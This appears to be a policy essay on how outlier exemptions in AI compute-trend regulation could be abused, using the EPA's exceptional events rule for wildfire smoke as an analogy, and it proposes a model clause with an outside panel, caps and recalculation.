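In 2023, the California Newsroom, MuckRock and the Guardian investigated how regulators used the rule. MuckRock's *How we compiled and analyzed air pollution data for 'Smoke, Screened'* explains that the EPA gave the journalists every monitor reading that agencies had flagged from January 2016 to January 2022.

The journalists found that local regulators had noted almost 700 exceptional events since 2016, and that EPA had adjusted the data for 139 of them. The adjustments affected more than 70 counties in 20 states and made the air that more than 21 million people breathed look cleaner than it was. Agencies flagged 19 wildfires in 2016, 52 in 2018, 65 in 2020 and 50 in 2021. With each county's days counted separately, EPA had removed 236 bad-air days because of wildfires and 121 because of high winds.

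Those numbers are small for a whole country, but one or two violations at a single monitor can put an area over the limit. In Nevada County, California, EPA removed 16 days in five years. The county still didn't meet the standard, but it avoided having to tighten its rules on local emissions. The smoke was a real outlier, but the county's background ozone was also rising, which the local regulator blamed on more trucks and warmer weather.

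The states could not approve their own requests, but business interests still lobbied for exclusions in more than half of the states that received them, sometimes as the only public voice. A later journal article, *Wildfire Smoke, the Clean Air Act, and the Exceptional Events Rule* (2025), found a growing gap between the air quality that regulators count and the quality of the air people breathe.

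The rule's defenders have a reasonable case. EPA's *Exceptional Events Powering the Great American Comeback Fact Sheet* (2025) argues that states often cannot prevent wildfire smoke, that counting it against them can be unfair, and that the paperwork is already burdensome. Regulators in the Midwest and Northeast blamed much of their smoke on Canadian provinces, whose forests they do not control. EPA also told the journalists that areas with repeated events must prepare plans to inform the public and reduce pollution.

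Michael Benjamin, a California air regulator, told KQED that meeting the standard does not necessarily mean that people are breathing clean air. He describes the law fairly, but his statement also shows how misleading the official record can be. In another KQED report, Stanford law professor Michael Wara objected that frequent use of a provision that was once rarely used undermines the purpose of the whole Act.

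The fairness argument applies only partly to AI. A company that has stayed on the old trend should not have to stop work because a competitor trained one enormous model, which is a good reason to leave that run out of the trend. But the competitor chose to train the model, so it is not like a county polluted by smoke from elsewhere, and the argument gives it no claim to an exemption from duties.

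### Changes to the rule since 2023

Most changes since 2023 would make exclusions easier. In March 2025, EPA's administrator told staff to revisit the 2016 rule and make more room for prescribed fires (*Administrator Zeldin Takes Action to Decrease Risk of Future Catastrophic Wildfires*, 2025). Crews light these fires to burn off vegetation that could feed a larger wildfire. EPA later said it expected to finish the new rule in 2026.

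Supporters say the existing system discourages prescribed burning, which they consider useful. Wood (2025), in *Prepared Statement of Jonathan Wood*, told a Senate committee that regulators routinely exclude wildfire smoke but penalize the less harmful smoke from prescribed fires. According to The Ritz Herald's *Senate Unanimously Passes Padilla Bill to Ease Prescribed Fire Rules*, Senator Alex Padilla's office says EPA has never approved a prescribed fire as an exceptional event, although its rules have allowed this since 2016.

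The House passed a bill on prescribed fires in April 2026 by 220 votes to 198. Opponents said it would also excuse pollution during droughts and extreme heat (Heller, 2026, *Bill to ease clean air rules for prescribed fire clears House*). The Senate passed its own bill unanimously in September, and the next step is negotiations with the House, according to Roll Call's *Wildfire bill to ease path for controlled burns passes Senate* (2026).

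The Senate bill would relax the standard of proof for prescribed fires and approve a state's application automatically if EPA failed to act within a year. Resources for the Future's *The Wildfire Emissions Protection Act May Have Unintended Consequences*, published in November, supports the bill's aim but warns that it could worsen the air in the Southeast and Great Plains. The article also notes that EPA generally accepts wildfires as exceptional without asking whether anyone could have prevented them. It proposes requiring states to manage fire risks properly before they can exclude wildfire smoke.

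### Who decides, and how often

An outlier exemption for AI is open to abuse if a developer can exclude any run it considers unrepresentative. The developer knows most about why its run was so large, but may also gain the most from calling it exceptional. Even researchers with no such stake, such as Sevilla and colleagues, have had to rely on their own judgment when deciding which runs are outliers.

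Developers should be able to apply to have a run excluded, but an outside body should decide, using a cutoff published in advance. The run should count unless that body excludes it. Automatic approval, as in the Senate's wildfire bill, would reward developers for overwhelming the regulator with paperwork. Since the outside body may still hear only from the developer, it should also publish each application and invite objections.

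Another fault is wording that has the regulator judge each run separately. Suppose the largest runs have been growing fourfold a year, and the regulator excludes any run at least twice as large as the trend predicts. After month 0, growth rises to 16-fold a year, which is double the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. The table shows what happens to the next three runs. All figures are invented.

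| Month | Size predicted by the old trend | Actual size | Actual size divided by prediction | Regulator's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 1 | Counts |
| 6 | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 | Excluded |
| 12 | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 | 4 | Excluded |
| 18 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 8 | Excluded |

With the three runs left out, the official trend still rises fourfold a year and the slope ratio stays at 1, although the true ratio is 2. By month 18, the field is a further 18 months ahead of the old trend, but a trigger based on the official figures has not fired. Each exclusion also makes the next one easier to justify, because the official trend doesn't change and every new run looks more extreme than the last.

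Three exclusions in a row are good evidence that the trend has changed, because three independent flukes of that size are very unlikely.

The rule should limit the total number of exclusions across all developers. If the limit applied to each developer separately, five developers could each exclude one run, and five large runs in a row would not count. The rule should also reject causes that are likely to recur. The EU's Digital Markets Act does not count annual sales events as outliers, whereas the US air rule can allow exclusions for wildfires every summer.

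### Waiting periods and baselines

If a persistence rule requires several high quarterly readings in a row and dates each model by its public release, developers' release schedules can determine whether the rule is triggered. A quarter without a strong release resets the count, even if developers are already using a new model internally.

The choice of date can change which quarter a model falls in. Claude Mythos Preview falls in the first quarter of 2026 if dated by its first internal use, and in the second if dated by its announcement. The regulator can fix the rule by dating models by the end of training or the first internal use, and by counting comparable models instead of quarters. The count then stays the same if no comparable model appears for a few months. For this to work, developers would have to report unreleased models confidentially.

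A rule can also fail if it resets the baseline after a jump. If the regulator in the opening example took the year of the large run as the new baseline, a second year of 40-fold growth would give a slope ratio of 1, and the record would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP without triggering a second alarm.

A moving baseline can hide gradual changes too. If the pace, in doublings per year, rises by 40% every year and the baseline is always the year before, the ratio stays at 1.4, just below a trigger of 1.5. After three such rises, growth has gone from fourfold to about 45-fold a year. If the baseline had stayed at the original pace, the ratio would have reached 1.96 after the second rise.

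To fix this, the rule should name the baseline years, which should change only by a public decision. The regulator should also publish how many months the field is ahead of the original trend line. Two level shifts of 12 months each would leave the later slope unchanged, but the published lead would be 24 months.

### Causes that outsiders cannot check

An attribution test creates another loophole if the regulator accepts the developer's own explanation for a speed-up. A company whose progress had doubled could credit its researchers or new chips and keep the evidence secret. Anthropic gave competitive reasons for withholding evidence about its own speed-up, and although those reasons may well be sincere, a less honest company could give the same ones.

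Regulators can close this loophole by counting the speed-up unless the developer shows a different cause to outside examiners with access to its records. The examiners can protect trade secrets by publishing only their conclusion and their confidence in it. If the developer refuses them access, the speed-up counts. Air regulators have an easier job because government agencies produce the pollution data and the readings are public.

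Developers could fairly object that they cannot prove AI played no part when most of their engineers use it every day. The examiners should therefore ask only whether some other cause probably explains most of the speed-up. They will still get some cases wrong, but a developer will no longer benefit from withholding the evidence.

### Fine-tuned and distilled models

An exemption for one model can also extend to smaller models trained with its help. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models by distilling them from a larger model, Behemoth. Developers often do this because small models are faster and cheaper to run, so an exemption can extend this way even if nobody is trying to avoid a rule.

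Current laws cover fine-tuning better than distillation. California, New York and the EU all count the compute used for fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned version of a model above the threshold is also above it.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains how an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have treated large and small modifications differently. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have created a new covered model. Less fine-tuning, or changes after training that were unrelated to fine-tuning, would have created a "covered model derivative". The governor vetoed the bill.

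A compute limit on modifications can miss important ones. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. That training took only about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the underlying model.

Distillation is harder to regulate. A smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", but usually only the compute used to train the student counts, not the compute used to train the teacher or produce its outputs. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic data, but its list of activities doesn't mention training the teacher.

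Epoch AI reports that compute rules also leave out the resources used to build reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, even though the quality of their feedback determines how well the training works.

If a teacher used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and its student needed 3% as much, as in the early DistilBERT case, the student's own training would take 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU threshold but below California's and New York's. The company would still be a frontier developer in California because of the teacher, but the student would not be a frontier model if only its own training compute counted.

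Counting the teacher's full compute toward every student's total would go too far, because it would cover many small models that nobody expects to be dangerous. A better rule would be that if a teacher is under limits because of a dangerous ability, its developer should have to test every student for that ability, however little compute the student used. Students that lack the ability would be exempt from the limits. This rule would require records of which models were trained on which outputs, and it would not catch a competitor that copied the teacher without permission.

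### A model clause

Many trend triggers don't need an exclusion. One giant run doesn't distort a median across developers, and without exclusions there are no applications to lobby over. Exclusions are most useful when the regulator fits a line to only a few runs. If the three-run example also had two earlier runs on the old trend, 12 and 6 months before its start, including the run at month 6 would raise the fitted slope by 30%.

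The clause below combines the repairs. Its numbers are suggestions that a regulator would have to adapt to how often comparable models come out.

1. **Scope.** The regulator may leave a training run out of the trend calculation. This does not free the developer, the model or any model trained on its outputs from any other duty.
2. **Outside decision.** A developer must apply within 30 days of finishing the run. A panel with no financial ties to AI developers decides within 60 days, after inviting objections. The run counts until the panel excludes it.
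3. **Burden of proof.** The developer must show that the run is at least twice the size predicted by the published trend, that a specific cause explains this, and that the cause is unlikely to recur within two years. The panel must be able to inspect the evidence. Larger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms do not qualify.
4. **Conditions.** The developer must have reported the run on time and met every safety duty that applies to the model.
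5. **Limit on number.** The panel may exclude only one run in any two-year period, counting all developers together.
6. **Expiry date.** An exclusion ends 12 months after the run, and the panel cannot renew it.
7. **Public record.** The regulator publishes the application, the panel's reasons and the trend with and without the run. It may withhold trade secrets, but not the result of either calculation.
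8. **Recalculation.** If a later comparable run from any developer is also at least twice the size predicted by the old trend, the excluded run goes back into the calculation. The regulator then counts any waiting period as if it had never excluded the run.

The causes ruled out in item 3 are the ordinary reasons why training runs grow. The Clean Air Act similarly does not count hot weather or lack of rain as exceptional, even though they make pollution worse. A government lending a company its supercomputer for a single project would be a better candidate for an exemption. Item 4 borrows from the proposal to make states manage fire risks before they can exclude smoke. The two calculations in item 7 bring back a form of the "but for" test, which is much easier to apply here than to air pollution because the regulator only has to fit the line twice.

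The panel will sometimes misjudge whether a cause will recur, but the recalculation limits the effect of these mistakes. In the three-run example, the panel could exclude the run at month 6. The run at month 12 is four times the predicted size, so the recalculation includes both runs and shows 16-fold annual growth and a slope ratio of 2. A trigger that requires two high readings would fire at month 12, just as it would have without the exclusion.

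If the run at month 12 were back on the old trend, the exclusion would expire at month 18. By then it would hardly be needed, because once the series also contained ordinary runs at months 12 and 18, including the large run would raise the fitted slope by only 3%.
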